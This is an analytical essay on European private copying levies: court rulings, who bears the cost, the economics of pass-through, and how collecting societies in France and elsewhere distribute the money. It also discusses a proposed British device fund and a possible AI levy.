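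The Court of Justice rejected such a test for EU law in *Copydan Båndkopi v Nokia Danmark* (2015), a Danish dispute over memory cards for mobile phones. States may charge for multifunction media even if copying is only a secondary function. The importance of that function can affect the rate, which can be zero where the harm is minimal. This is a reasonable answer to the Austrian problem, but it leaves the whole problem to whoever sets the tariff, who must work out what share of a phone's use is private copying. The French surveys struggled to do this.

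Cloud storage further weakens the link between the levy and the copy, since the copy may sit in a remote data centre. In *Austro-Mechana v Strato* (2022), the Court of Justice held that the private copying exception can include copies in the cloud, but that states need not charge cloud providers if rightsholders receive fair compensation in some other way. CISAC explains that the Netherlands adds a surcharge for cloud copying to the levy on computers, phones and tablets, which buyers pay even if they never use cloud storage.

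Some countries plan to charge for each cloud user based on how much storage they use, according to the compliance consultancy 1cc Consulting. That would match the amount of copying more closely but could charge people twice, because they usually open their files on a phone or computer that already carries a levy.

France has charged a levy on refurbished phones since 2021, although the first buyer may already have paid one on the same phone. One argument for charging again is that the second owner makes new copies. But if the first levy was meant to cover copying over the phone's whole life, the second charges for some of the same years again. Refurbishers also objected that they sell cheaper phones to buyers who care a lot about price. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, later annulled the tariff commission's rates, as reported in Creative Industries News' *France’s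 highest administrative court annuals the agreement on private copying rates*.

An AI levy based on what devices can do might cover every phone or laptop able to run a model. Such a levy would be hard to avoid, but it would charge many people who never used AI and miss much of the use that takes place in data centres.

### Does revenue follow copying?

Levy revenue in the EU rose from €172.6 million in 2001 to €567.8 million in 2004. Kretschmer attributes the rise to the 2001 directive's requirement of fair compensation, though cheap CD burners may also have contributed. Revenue then stayed near €550 million for several years and dropped to €414.9 million in 2009, as blank discs went out of use and manufacturers contested levies on newer products. In 2010, the industry was refusing to pay about €192 million that collecting societies in nine countries claimed for mobile phones.

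Surveys in Finland have measured a decline in private copying. The societies that contributed to WIPO's survey believed instead that people were copying more, and that revenue was falling because the law did not yet cover the devices they used. On either account, revenue no longer tracked the amount of copying.

Revenue figures also suggest that tariffs did not closely measure harm. CISAC reports nearly flat real revenue from 2007 to 2024, apart from a 2016 peak that came from legal settlements, even though many listeners replaced their music files with streaming subscriptions in those years. Alaoui and colleagues attribute the earlier growth in France to new kinds of storage device and larger capacities. They thought the tariffs relied on an idea of private copying that no longer matched how people consumed music and films.

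For rightsholders, this stability is an advantage. It is harder to defend to the buyers, who are supposed to be paying for harm.

### When the buyer is a business

A company that buys discs to store blueprints owes musicians nothing for them, but the importer who pays the levy often can't know where the discs will end up. Some countries used to deal with this by charging a lower, averaged rate on every disc. Suppose that 60 of every 100 discs go to households and 40 to offices, and that the right levy on a household disc is ten cents. The collecting society can charge ten cents on the 60 household discs or six cents on all 100, and receives €6 either way. The second method needs no paperwork, but offices pay €2.40 of the total.

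Six countries in WIPO's survey allowed for business use by averaging it into the rate, and 15 gave exemptions or refunds. After the *Padawan* ruling, averaging was hard to defend in the EU, and member states had to exempt business buyers or refund them.

France passed a law that gave business buyers exemptions and refunds, but few used them. Alaoui and colleagues estimated that in 2021 these covered only about 7% of the phones and 11% of the tablets sold to business customers. They recommended letting firms prove business use with little more than a signed declaration, and having trade bodies and accountants tell firms about the scheme. They estimated that a more thorough reform, exempting business purchases from the start, would have cost €45 million a year for phones and tablets, or roughly 15% of all French levy revenue. Collecting societies would therefore lose substantial revenue if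 the refund system worked well.

Companies that trade across borders face a related problem when a manufacturer pays the levy in one country and a wholesaler then exports the goods to another that charges its own. The manufacturer needs documents from the wholesaler to claim a refund, and some firms told Vitorino that refunds took years to arrive. He proposed collecting the levy from retailers instead, because they know which country they are selling in and can usually tell whether a customer is a business, for example from a VAT number.

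Collecting societies, however, preferred to deal with importers and manufacturers, which are far fewer than shops. Vitorino accepted that retailers could manage at most a handful of different rates. As a fallback, he proposed exempting manufacturers in advance on the share of their goods that normally went to businesses or abroad. But he recognised that a manufacturer would probably charge all its wholesalers the same price and keep the saving, so a business that bought a computer would gain nothing.

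The Court of Justice again considered the levy on business sales in Case C-822/24, *bluechip Computer v ZPÜ*, on 15 January 2026 (LexisNexis, *IP updates*, 2026). ZPÜ, the German agency, had claimed the levy on computers that bluechip sold between 2014 and 2017. A Munich court had presumed that even computers sold to commercial customers would also be used for private copying, and ordered bluechip to pay because the company had not proved otherwise.

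The Court of Justice accepted a presumption of private copying as long as the seller can rebut it. Wolters Kluwer's *Exemptions and compensation schemes for commercial users* explains why the presumption can cover equipment sold to businesses. An employee may copy music onto an office laptop, the company may later sell that laptop to a private buyer, and a self-employed person may use one computer for both work and private purposes. A seller can obtain an exemption if the business customer declares in writing that it will not use the equipment for private copying and the authorities can check the declaration. States must also refund levies that businesses should not have paid, through a procedure that is not excessively difficult.

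Wolters Kluwer considers the judgment unspectacular, and it follows the earlier cases. In practice, the seller must still collect the evidence, possibly years after the sale. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that under the German rule, a seller can rebut the presumption by showing that it supplies only businesses that do not resell to consumers. A wholesaler with mixed customers will find that difficult. Given the French figures, it is also unclear how few businesses can obtain a refund before a court decides that the procedure is too difficult.

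Business buyers are exempt because the private copying exception does not apply to them. There would be no such reason to exempt businesses from an AI charge that compensated displaced workers, since companies that use AI are the most likely to replace staff with it. If the charge compensated authors instead, any exemption for businesses would depend on which uses the law permitted in return for payment.

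### A device fund for Britain

Britain tried to allow private copying without a levy and failed in court, and it may now adopt one. On 25 October 2026 the heads of four British collecting societies, which represent writers, performers and visual artists, published a letter in *The Guardian* urging the government to set up a device fund. Manufacturers or importers would pay once for each device, typically 1% to 3% of its sale value, and collecting societies would distribute the money. Supporters expect the fund to raise £250 million to £300 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Collecting Society Leaders Urge Device Fund as Government Seeks More Evidence*.

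On an £800 phone the payment would be between £8 and £24, well above the flat €3.50 in the Netherlands. Eligible sales would have to total between about £8 billion and £30 billion a year, depending on the rate, to raise the expected sum. If the payment were a percentage of the price, revenue would keep up with rising phone prices. But the payment would be higher on a phone with a better camera than on a cheaper model with the same storage, even though the difference in price has nothing to do with copying songs or books.

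The letter linked the appeal to a plan by the AI company Anthropic to commit 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund. But the proposal concerns copying and storage on devices, and its supporters do not present it in their materials as payment for AI training. The government has replied that streaming may have reduced private copying and that it needs more evidence about what people do now. Buyers would get nothing in return for the charge unless Parliament also restored the permission to copy that the High Court quashed.

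## Who bears the cost, and what behaviour the levy changes

Manufacturers and importers pay the levy to the collecting society, but in 1971 the German constitutional court assumed that their customers ultimately bore it. Economists call the share of a charge that buyers bear through higher prices its pass-through. A Dutch phone buyer pays the whole €3.50 levy if pass-through is full, while the manufacturer or the shop earns €3.50 less on each phone if there is none.

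### How a €10 levy divides

In a competitive market, how buyers and sellers split the cost of a levy depends on how strongly each group reacts to price. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which sellers cut the quantity they offer when the amount they keep per sale falls by 1%.

Suppose a small levy t on a device priced at p raises the buyer's price by x. Sellers then keep t − x less than before. Purchases fall by e_d × x/p, and the quantity on offer falls by e_s × (t − x)/p. In equilibrium the two are equal:

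e_d × x = e_s × (t − x), so x/t = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

Buyers therefore bear most of the levy when sellers respond more strongly to price than buyers do. In a small country that imports all its phones, local buyers pay nearly all of it, because manufacturers can sell the phones elsewhere, which makes the elasticity of supply, e_s, very high.

Suppose people buy one million devices a year at €200, with e_d = 1.5 and e_s = 4.5. Pass-through is 4.5/6, or 75%, so a €10 levy raises the price to €207.50, and sellers keep €197.50. The price rises by 3.75%, so sales fall by 1.5 times that, which is 5.625%, or 56,250 devices. The levy raises about €9.4 million on the remaining sales, of which buyers bear €7.1 million and sellers €2.4 million (the parts are rounded).

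The lost sales are a further cost, which economists call the excess burden. Some of these sales would have been barely worthwhile, while others would have benefited buyer and seller by almost €10 between them. The average is about €5, so the excess burden is ½ × €10 × 56,250, or about €0.28 million. That is 3% of the money raised. For Q devices, the general formula is:

excess burden ≈ ½ × Q × (t²/p) × e_s e_d / (e_s + e_d)

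Excess burden rises with the square of the levy, so doubling the levy to €20 would quadruple the burden to about €1.1 million but raise less than twice as much money. A low levy on many products therefore creates less excess burden than a high levy on a few.

### When one company sets the price

A company with market power already charges more than its costs, and how much it raises its price in response to a levy depends on the shape of the demand curve. The legal scholar Glynn Lunney's *The Death of Copyright* (2001) cites the textbook result that a monopolist may raise its price by more or less than the levy.

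Suppose a monopolist makes a device for €100 and sells it for €200. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and reaches zero at €300, the most profitable price is halfway between €300 and the cost. A €10 levy raises the cost to €110 and the price to €205, so buyers bear half the levy. If the elasticity of demand is instead 2 at every price, the most profitable price is twice the cost, and the same levy raises the price by €20, twice the levy, to €220.

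The excess burden is also much larger. In the straight-line case, sales fall by 50,000 devices. The buyers who drop out each valued the device at more than €200, and it cost only €100 to make. The levy raises €9.5 million, but the lost value is about €5.1 million and the monopolist's profit falls by €9.75 million, which is more than the levy raises.

### Shop prices in twenty countries

Kretschmer looked for evidence of pass-through in the prices of printers, Apple's iPod Touch and tablet computers. For each of 20 countries, he recorded the lowest online price in April 2011, including VAT, and converted it to euros. The sample included the four countries that produced about three quarters of EU levy revenue, several of their neighbours, countries without levies, such as Britain, and the manufacturers' home markets. Some of his figures are below, with the levy in brackets.

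| Country | VAT | HP Officejet 4500 | HP Laserjet M1132 | iPod Touch 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19% | €68 (€12) | €174 (€40) | €299 (none) |
| Netherlands | 19% | €70 (none) | €141 (none) | €349 (none) |
| Belgium | 21% | €89 (€4.70) | €131 (€56.54) | €379 (€3) |
| Britain | 20% | €68 (none) | €144 (none) | €301 (none) |
| France | 19.6% | €73 (none) | €135 (none) | €353 (€15) |
| Sweden | 25% | €101 (none) | €154 (none) | €459 (€19.40) |

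The Officejet cost the same in Germany, which had a €12 levy, as in Britain, which had none. Across all 20 countries, its price correlated only weakly (0.29) with the total of levy and VAT, and Kretschmer concluded that printer makers seemed to absorb the levy. The correlation for the iPod Touch was strong (0.84). He inferred that Apple could pass on the full charge because it sold a premium product through selected shops. In general, he found similar prices across Europe whatever the levy, except in Scandinavia, where people paid more.

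The iPod result is weaker than it looks. Most of the total charge was VAT, which made up €88 of the €107 in Sweden. VAT is a percentage of the price, so it is higher wherever the device costs more, even if sellers pass nothing on. The correlation between price and the levy alone is about 0.47, and it drops to about 0.20 without Sweden. For the Officejet it is about −0.21. Prices also varied for reasons unrelated to levies. The same iPod cost €90 more in Luxembourg than in Britain, though neither country charged a levy on it.

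The Laserjet prices suggest instead that buyers paid much of the levy. Germany and the Netherlands had the same VAT rate, but the printer cost €33 more in Germany, which is most of the €40 levy. It was similarly expensive in Austria, where the levy was €36.85. Belgium doesn't fit this pattern, since it had the highest levy and one of the lowest online prices, although a Belgian shop charged €180. So even for printers, it isn't clear that manufacturers absorbed the levy.

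Will Page, chief economist of the British collecting society PRS for Music, criticised the study in unpublished slides, pointing out that firms sell printers cheaply and earn their profit on ink. Kretschmer (2012) replied in *Evidence-based policy -- or policy-based evidence?* that this didn't explain why German and British prices were so similar. But it may explain part of the similarity, because a company that loses a printer sale also loses years of ink sales, so it has a reason to absorb the levy. It could also recover the money through the price of ink, which the study did not record.

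Page also objected that sellers in a perfectly competitive market could not absorb a levy. Kretschmer agreed, but said he had studied real markets, and manufacturers had told him in interviews that they were prepared to absorb it. He accepted that a larger study should follow prices over time and adjust for exchange rates and purchasing power.

Prices can be similar across Europe even if buyers bear the whole levy. Suppose a company sells a million devices in countries with a €10 levy and a million elsewhere, and charges the same price everywhere. It can recover the €10 million by adding €5 to every device. Buyers then cover the full €10 million, half of them in countries without a levy, but comparing prices between countries shows no effect. Kretschmer's prices come from a single month, so they can't show who pays. A better test would follow prices before and after a levy changed, and would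 include countries where the same manufacturer sold the product without a levy.

### Two studies of abolition

Oxera's *Is there a case for copyright levies?* (2011) estimated that abolishing levies would benefit the EU by between €975 million and €1.88 billion a year. Nokia, which made phones and sold music, had commissioned the consultancy to write it. The estimate breaks down as follows:

| Yearly gain, € million | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
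|---|---|---|
| Device buyers and manufacturers | 541 | 541 |
| Music buyers | 226 | 713 |
| Record companies | 223 | 548 |
| Songwriters and performers | −15 | 78 |
| Total | 975 | 1,880 |

The first row is the same in both columns. The rest depends mainly on how much digital music sales would grow after abolition, which Oxera assumed to be 50% for the lowest estimate and 100% for the highest. Oxera argued that levies discouraged licensing, partly because some collecting societies licensed only the first download so that they could claim a levy on later copies. It also noted that digital music sales in the EU were a third of those in the United States, though the two economies were similar in size. But the EU also had many separate licensing systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of levies.

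The €541 million may also overstate the gain to society. In the €10 example, buyers and sellers lose €9.7 million, but €9.4 million of that goes to the collecting society. Abolishing the levy would mostly return that money to buyers and sellers. Oxera put total levy collections at about €500 million in 2009, yet it counted only €174 million in lost levy income for songwriters, performers and record companies. Film-makers, publishers and cultural funds also received levy money, but the total leaves out their losses. Much of the gain may therefore be income that other people would lose.

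Oxera assumed that 75% of the levy was passed on to buyers, and that the elasticities of demand and supply for mobile phones were both 2. With those elasticities, a competitive market would pass on only half of the levy, so the higher figure needs another explanation, such as market power.

Rightsholders' organisations asked another consultancy, Compass Lexecon, to respond. IMPALA's *Private Copying Remuneration* (2012), a press release from the association of independent music companies, summarises the reply. Compass Lexecon argued that without levies, rightsholders would invest less in new music and films, which would make copying devices less attractive. Consumers would lose in the long run, and manufacturers might too. It also found that digital music sales were closely correlated with income growth and internet access, and that levies had no real effect on those sales.

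The consultancy EconLaw had made a similar case for European authors' societies in 2007. According to the blog post *economic analysis of private copy* (2007), it estimated that levies would increase the stock of music titles by about 1.5% over 25 years and total welfare by about 2.8%. EconLaw accepted that levies hurt device buyers and manufacturers in the short run, so its estimated welfare gain depends on the extra music. Oxera, by contrast, calculated that only 0.02% of songwriters would stop writing if levies disappeared, because most earned little from them.

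The consultancies therefore disagree about how much music creation the levies fund and how many licensed sales they prevent. Oxera's reasoning about music creation is more convincing for songwriters, because a small payment is unlikely to decide whether someone writes songs. It is less clear that the reasoning holds for companies that invest in recordings. Streaming later spread through Europe while levies remained in force, which counts against Oxera's assumption that digital music could not grow unless they were abolished. Streaming might still have grown faster without them.

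### Buying from across the border

Differences in levy rates give buyers a reason to order from abroad. Around 2012, the levy on a hundred blank CDs was €35 in France and €6.20 in Germany. If shops passed the levy on in full, a French buyer could save €28.80 by ordering from a German shop. Avoiding a levy of a few euros on a phone would save barely enough to cover the postage.

A seller can also try to avoid the levy in both countries. Opus, a German company, sold blank discs and other media to Dutch consumers through Dutch-language websites. Under its contracts, a carrier delivered the goods on the customer's behalf, so Opus argued that each customer was the importer and owed the levy. Opus paid no levy in either country, and Stichting de Thuiskopie, the Dutch collecting organisation, was unlikely to find every household that had ordered from it.

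In *Stichting de Thuiskopie v Opus* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a country with a private copying exception must ensure that rightsholders actually receive fair compensation for harm on its territory, even if the seller is based in another member state. If the Dutch collecting organisation could not collect the levy from buyers, national courts had to interpret Dutch law to let the organisation collect it from the commercial seller. The principle would also suit a charge on AI services sold from abroad, provided a court can enforce the charge against the company.

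The ruling settled who owed the money, but collecting societies still have to find the sellers, as German societies did with imported recorders. Evasion also limits pass-through, because a shop that pays the levy can't easily add it to the price if a competitor avoids it. This might explain why the Laserjet was so cheap online in Belgium, but Kretschmer recorded prices, not purchases, so his figures aren't enough to confirm it.

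### Paying for other people's copies

Everyone who buys a given device pays the same levy, however much they copy. Poort describes this as light copiers subsidising heavy ones. Suppose one blank disc in five ends up holding a copied album, and each copy costs the record company €5 in profit. A levy of €1 on every disc would cover the loss, but people who store photographs or documents would pay four fifths of the levy.

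The unfairness grows with the levy. Lunney considered a levy that would make copying a popular CD as expensive as buying one, so that a blank disc might cost ten dollars. He thought such a levy could be fair and efficient only if nearly everyone used the discs for the same purpose.

A charge meant to discourage a harmful activity, such as a pollution tax, normally rises with the activity. A private copying levy discourages people from buying a phone, but it doesn't rise with the number of songs they then copy onto it. The mismatch between the levy and the amount of copying may be large for phones, since Oxera cited surveys in which relatively few owners used them to play lawful private copies.

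Refunds remove part of the subsidy when businesses can obtain them, but private buyers who never copy anything cannot get a refund.

### Payments in dispute

Manufacturers have often withheld levies and then disputed them in court. After Germany switched to negotiated rates in 2008, they withheld about €20 million in disputed levies, according to Kretschmer, and the sums at stake soon grew. In January 2013 Vitorino wrote of an "unprecedented number of new cases" before the Court of Justice on private copying and photocopying levies, and listed eight references from four countries.

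A levy can affect prices while it is still in dispute. If a manufacturer thought it had an even chance of owing the €36 that the German collecting agency demanded for a phone in 2011, it would expect to pay €18 on average and might add some of that to the price. If it won in court, it would keep the extra money, and its customers would probably get none of it back. If it had added nothing and lost, it could not bill people who had bought their phones years earlier. In both cases, rightsholders would have to wait for their money, and some of it would go to lawyers.

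### New copying technology

Lunney's main economic objection to levies is that they weaken the incentive to develop new copying devices. The company that first sells a new copying technology usually has some market power for a while, because it has a patent or is ahead of its competitors. Its profits in those years are the reward for developing the technology, and a levy takes part of them.

In the monopoly example, the manufacturer earns €100 million before the levy and €90.25 million after it. If the device cost €95 million to develop and sold for only one year, the levy would turn a profitable project into a loss-making one. Oxera added that a levy based on storage could discourage manufacturers from building devices with large memories, and that unpredictable rates made it harder to plan products years ahead.

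The launch dates Kretschmer reports suggest that companies paid little attention to levies when they introduced tablets. Apple first sold the iPad in Europe on 28 May 2010, in countries including Germany, France and Italy, where it might have owed a levy on computers. It did not sell the iPad in Ireland and the Netherlands, which had no such levy, until 23 July. Samsung launched its Galaxy Tab in Germany three weeks earlier than in Britain. A tablet manufacturer told Kretschmer by email that his interpretation was right.

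But the launch dates are weak evidence against Lunney. Germany and France are large markets, so companies had good reason to launch there anyway. The highest possible levy was €12.15, about 3% of the German price of an iPad. Most importantly, launch dates exist only for products that companies developed, so they can't show whether a levy kept someone from developing a product at all. Lunney didn't measure that either. His argument is strongest for a device that people buy mainly for copying and that carries a high levy, such as an early music player.

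A levy can also help an inventor if it comes with protection from lawsuits. A company that would otherwise face years of litigation might prefer to pay a few euros per device. AEG and Loewe Opta probably agreed to pay GEMA for this reason. The American act of 1992 imposed a levy and, in return, barred lawsuits against consumers for non-commercial copying of music on recorders designed for that purpose.

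### Levies compared with general taxes

All taxes discourage something, so the damage a levy does should be compared with that of other ways of raising the same money. Oxera's *An economic case for copyright levies?* (2011) suggested that general public funding might be a more efficient way to support music if the market produced too little of it. The legal scholar Neil Netanel, in *Non-commercial Use Levy*, preferred a levy that would allow people to share files freely as long as they made no money from it. Poort also draws on Netanel for the point that a levy may reduce demand less than VAT does.

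A general tax has a much smaller advantage over the levy than the excess burden formula suggests. Under the formula, spreading the same €9.4 million over a hundred times as many sales of similar goods would cut the excess burden to about a hundredth. But VAT in most of Europe is already around 20%, on phones as well as other goods. Either the levy or a general tax would come on top of VAT and reduce VAT revenue by discouraging sales.

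A levy is easier to justify when buyers get something in return. If permission to share files makes a device worth €10 more to everyone who buys it, a €10 levy need not reduce sales. A rise in VAT gives buyers no benefit of this kind. Netanel proposed a much wider permission than existing levies provide, so his argument supports his own scheme better than it supports those levies. People copied at home before the law allowed it, so many buyers would pay little extra for permission to continue.

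Supporters of an AI charge could use the same argument if the charge came with a licence to train models on copyrighted works. The argument would not support a charge that paid for retraining workers, because the companies and customers who bore the cost would gain no new permission.

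## How the money is divided, and what happens when the state holds it

Collecting societies divide levies and also license music and other works, because cafés that play music cannot negotiate with every composer individually. SACEM, the French society for songwriters and music publishers, dates from 1851 and has more than 210,000 members.

### Why levy money goes through a society

Collecting societies are even harder to do without when the money comes from levies, because most individual payments are tiny. Half of the French authors and performers who received levy money in 2020 got less than €80, according to Alaoui and colleagues. A songwriter who had to collect that sum from all the phone makers and importers would probably spend more on paperwork than the money was worth. The importers would have to deal with nearly 200,000 claimants. Many laws have therefore followed the German act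 of 1965 in letting only a collecting society claim the levy, a rule lawyers call mandatory collective management.

The rule saves paperwork but leaves rightsholders dependent on their collecting society, because a songwriter who dislikes how it divides the levy cannot bill importers separately. With a streaming service, the songwriter can at least in principle refuse the terms.

In France one body, Copie France, collects the levy and many others divide it. In 2022 it collected €305.1 million and passed the money to other societies, some of which passed it on again. The figure comes from *Les flux et ratios financiers (2019-2022)* (2024), a report by the Commission de contrôle des organismes de gestion des droits d'auteur et des droits voisins, the public body that supervises the French societies.

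### Following €100

CFC is the French society for press and book publishers. Its leaflet for newspapers, *Copie privée numérique de la presse* (2025), shows what happened to the publishers' share of the levy on copied press articles. The amounts in the leaflet are what CFC received after Copie France deducted its own costs.

| Step | Amount | Per €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Received from Copie France in 2024 | €2,822,205 | €100.00 |
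| Cultural projects (25%) | −€705,551 | −€25.00 |
| CFC's costs (3% of the rest) | −€63,500 | −€2.25 |
| Reserve for late claims (2.5% of what is left) | −€51,329 | −€1.82 |
| Old reserve released | +€40,797 | +€1.45 |
| Available to publishers in 2025 | €2,042,622 | €72.38 |

CFC then divides the €72.38 among five types of publication, using a survey of what people copy. Regional newspapers received 21% of it, or €15.19.

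To divide this among individual newspapers, CFC relies on a 2014 survey in which 32% of copies from the regional press were scans of the printed paper, 48% came from websites and 20% were phone photographs. CFC divides the first share of the money by print circulation, the second by page views on the newspapers' websites and the third by page views in their apps. Daily papers get 93.5% of the money and weeklies, which have simpler rules, get the rest. A daily with 5% of the circulation, 10% of the website views and 2% of the app views would receive about €27,300, or 97 cents of the original €100.

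Nobody in this process has counted how often people copy that newspaper. The survey shows how people were copying more than ten years ago, and the audience figures show what they read last year. A recipe that thousands of readers save counts for no more than a football score they look at once. It is also hard to see why page views in an app should determine who gets paid for photographs.

Music societies have the same problem. Alaoui and colleagues found that most French societies estimate copying from the other royalties they pay, especially for streaming. But people may have little reason to copy a song they can stream whenever they like. Direct surveys of copying also have drawbacks, such as unstable income. SAJE, a small society for the creators of television game shows, gets all its income from the levy, and the Commission de contrôle found that this income varied sharply with the measured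 rate of copying. That income fell by 16% between 2019 and 2022, after rising by 29% in the previous period.

A publisher must sign a mandate and send CFC an invoice to be paid. CFC keeps the reserve until the legal deadline for claims has passed, so money it set aside in 2019 went to publishers in 2025. In general, when a French society cannot find the owner of a payment within five years, the money goes to cultural projects.

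CFC spends unusually little on administration. French societies that publish the cost of handling levy money generally keep between 6% and 15% of that money. In Switzerland, SWISSPERFORM's *Rapport annuel 2025* gives a net cost rate of 11.04% across all the society's tariffs. Costs add up when money passes through several societies. If two societies each keep 8%, €84.64 of every €100 is left. All of SACEM's levy money passes through another society, SDRM, which does nothing to divide it, and Alaoui and colleagues questioned whether that step was needed.

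### Composer, performer, publisher

French law also fixes the share each category of rightsholder gets. For music, half goes to authors, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers. For films, these three groups get a third each, and for texts and images, authors and publishers get half each. Parliament chose these shares in 1985, partly to guarantee performers a significant part of the new income.

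The fixed shares help performers a great deal, because they receive half of the levy money that goes to performers and record producers together. Under a 2022 French music industry agreement, a producer usually pays performers only 11% or 13% of what it receives from a streaming service. By setting the shares itself, the legislature can give performers more than they would get by bargaining, which also matters for proposals to pay creators from an AI levy.

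No common principle seems to determine the shares. Kretschmer found that music authors received a third of the levy on audio copying in Sweden and three quarters in Switzerland, though copying was presumably similar in both countries.

In *Hewlett-Packard Belgium v Reprobel* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union set one limit on how states can divide levy money. Reprobel, a Belgian society, collected a levy on printers and copiers, and Belgian law gave half of it to publishers. The 2001 copyright directive grants the right to control copying to authors, performers, film and record producers and broadcasters, but not to publishers, so the Court held that the private copying exception caused publishers no harm that required compensation. Belgium could not give publishers half of the authors' money unless it required them to let the authors benefit from it, at least indirectly.

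In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a long-standing practice, holding that VG Wort, the German writers' society, had no right to pay publishers a standard share of authors' levy income. Publishers had to return money they had already received. They then persuaded the EU to change the law, and since 2019 member states may give a publisher part of the compensation if an author has transferred or licensed rights to it. Because the publisher's share depends on its contract with the author, the new rule does little for an author who had to accept poor terms.

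### What reaches one person

Alaoui and colleagues obtained anonymous lists of individual payments from eight French societies. The table shows 2020 figures for four of these societies, after the deduction for cultural projects. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Society | Recipients | Median | Mean | Mean of top 1% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACEM (songwriters and composers) | 35,451 | €20 | €480 | €26,107 | 54% |
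| Adami (performers) | 35,399 | €113 | €660 | €20,850 | 32% |
| SACD (drama and film authors) | 6,808 | €225 | €1,380 | €44,273 | 32% |
| SOFIA (book authors) | 9,669 | €128 | €262 | €2,769 | 11% |

At SACEM, about 350 people received more than half of the money. SOFIA's payments are more equal, because societies for texts and images often give all their members part of the money as a flat sum. Paying strictly in proportion to copying makes sense as compensation for harm, provided the estimates of copying are right, but it adds little to most writers' and musicians' incomes. The inspectors put the mean payment across all the societies at €600, but their figures for the eight societies imply about €410, so the typical gain may be even smaller than their summary suggests.

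Most recipients get very little levy money, but it makes up more than 40% of their royalties, mainly because their other royalties are also tiny. About 1,600 production companies received a median of €1,480 and a mean of almost €29,000. This levy money came to between 1% and 4% of the value they added. The inspectors could not tell whether the money had led to any recording or film that would not otherwise exist.

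People often quote an even smaller figure from Kretschmer's study, that recording artists receive less than €0.01 per album. The evidence for it is thin, because it comes only from statements that Younison, a lobby group for artists, collected from six members of SABAM, the Belgian authors' society. The six had together sold about 1.1 million albums and received €819 in levy money, or less than a tenth of a cent per album.

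These payments were for writing songs and do not include anything the same people received as performers. Six people are also too few to represent a profession. The levy made up 4% of SABAM's revenue but only about 0.4% of these six members' income from the society, and the statements do not explain the gap. The French lists are much better evidence, and they also show that most people receive very little.

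Private copying levies are also a small source of income for authors' societies, making up 3% of the €13.97 billion they collected worldwide in 2024, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025).

### Money for festivals and hardship funds

Many countries set aside part of the levy for social and cultural purposes before dividing the rest. Social funds provide support such as pensions and emergency help, and cultural funds support concerts, training and new work. Kretschmer's survey found deductions between 0% and 33%, with the highest in Denmark. Austrian law went further and assigned half of the revenue to such funds.

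French societies must spend a quarter of their levy income on new work, live performance, artists' training and arts education. This is about €75 million a year and, with other money from the societies, pays for more than 10,000 grants. Three music societies together gave festivals €12.3 million in 2019, almost as much as the €13.7 million that the culture ministry's regional offices and the national centre for popular music gave music festivals in 2017.

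The performers' society Adami spent €14.7 million on 1,461 projects in 2025 (Adami, 2026). Part of this went to theatre and concert companies under fixed criteria, and committees of artists chose other projects. The grants and programmes helped 7,148 artists, while Adami paid royalties of all kinds to 97,050. A separate hardship fund gave 115 artists an average of about €2,070 each.

Pooling the money makes sense when individual payments are so small. If SACEM abolished the deduction, the songwriter who now gets the median €20 would get about €27. An extra €7 will not help anyone make a record, but a grant from the pooled money might. But the levy exists to compensate people whose work is copied, and the songwriter who loses €7 may not be the one who gets the grant.

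When the music society Austro-Mechana claimed the levy on blank media that Amazon sold in Austria, Amazon argued that it owed nothing, partly because half of the money went to funds rather than directly to rightsholders. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted such funds as indirect compensation, provided that they actually benefit the people entitled to compensation and that their rules do not discriminate. National courts have to check both conditions.

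The ban on discrimination matters most to foreign artists. In 2025, Adami paid 56,695 artists who belonged to societies abroad, 58% of all the artists it paid. When people in France copy a Canadian singer's records, a quarter of the resulting levy goes to cultural projects, and a grant to a theatre in Lyon, for example, is unlikely to benefit the singer. Even a fund that is formally open to foreigners can spend nearly all its money on local artists.

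It is also unclear what counts as "culture". Adami gave €343,000 to eight trade unions in 2025. Alaoui and colleagues had already asked the government to clarify whether the cultural quarter could pay for organisations that defend the profession. This is a problem for funds of this kind, because grant recipients may also help to defend the levy.

### Who controls the society

A society that collects the levy usually has a monopoly. A single collector is convenient for importers, but neither they nor the rightsholders can switch to another if it becomes expensive. In the Netherlands the public supervisor, the CvTA, reported that 24 organisations collected €630 million in 2024, 5% more than the year before. Their costs rose by 13.1%, well above inflation. Costs may rise for good reasons, such as new software, but without a competitor for comparison it is hard to tell what the work should cost.

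Members can in theory control costs by voting, but higher earners often get more votes. This is partly reasonable, because a songwriter who lives on royalties has more at stake than someone who receives €20, but it gives the most power to people who already benefit from the existing rules. At SACEM, 88% of recipients share 10% of the levy money, so if votes were exactly proportional to these payments, the other 12% would have 90% of the votes.

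Foreign rightsholders have even less influence, since their money usually reaches them through a society in their own country that has an agreement with the one collecting it. French societies used to treat broadcasting royalties for many foreign recordings, mostly by American artists, as money they could not distribute, and spent it on cultural projects. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that performers from outside Europe had a right to those royalties, even if their countries offered Europeans nothing in return. The case concerned broadcasting royalties, not private copying levies, but it shows how a society can come to rely on money that belongs to people who cannot vote in it.

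In July 2011, Spanish police searched the Madrid headquarters of SGAE, the authors' society that had brought the *Padawan* case, and arrested its president and several others. Confidence in SGAE, the country's largest society, collapsed. Investigators suspected that its money had gone to companies with links to one of its subsidiaries. The president resigned, but a court acquitted him years later. Even so, thousands of members had no easy way to find out what such companies did with their money.

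The EU had begun consulting on new rules before the scandal and adopted them in Directive 2014/26. Each society must hold a general assembly of its members at least once a year, set up a body to supervise its managers and publish an annual transparency report. It must also tell each rightsholder what it has paid them and what it has deducted. It should normally pay rightsholders within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, and it may not treat foreign rightsholders worse than its own members. The directive still lets societies weight votes by earnings or length of membership, as long as the criteria are fair and proportionate.

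French practice has improved slowly since then. In *Les obligations de transparence et d'information des organismes de gestion collective* (2025), the Commission de contrôle found that all 24 societies now publish a transparency report. SCPA, which passes money to two record producers' societies, issued its first only in 2024, after a long dispute between the two. Copie France, which handles the entire levy, had left the required auditor's statement out of its report and promised to add it.

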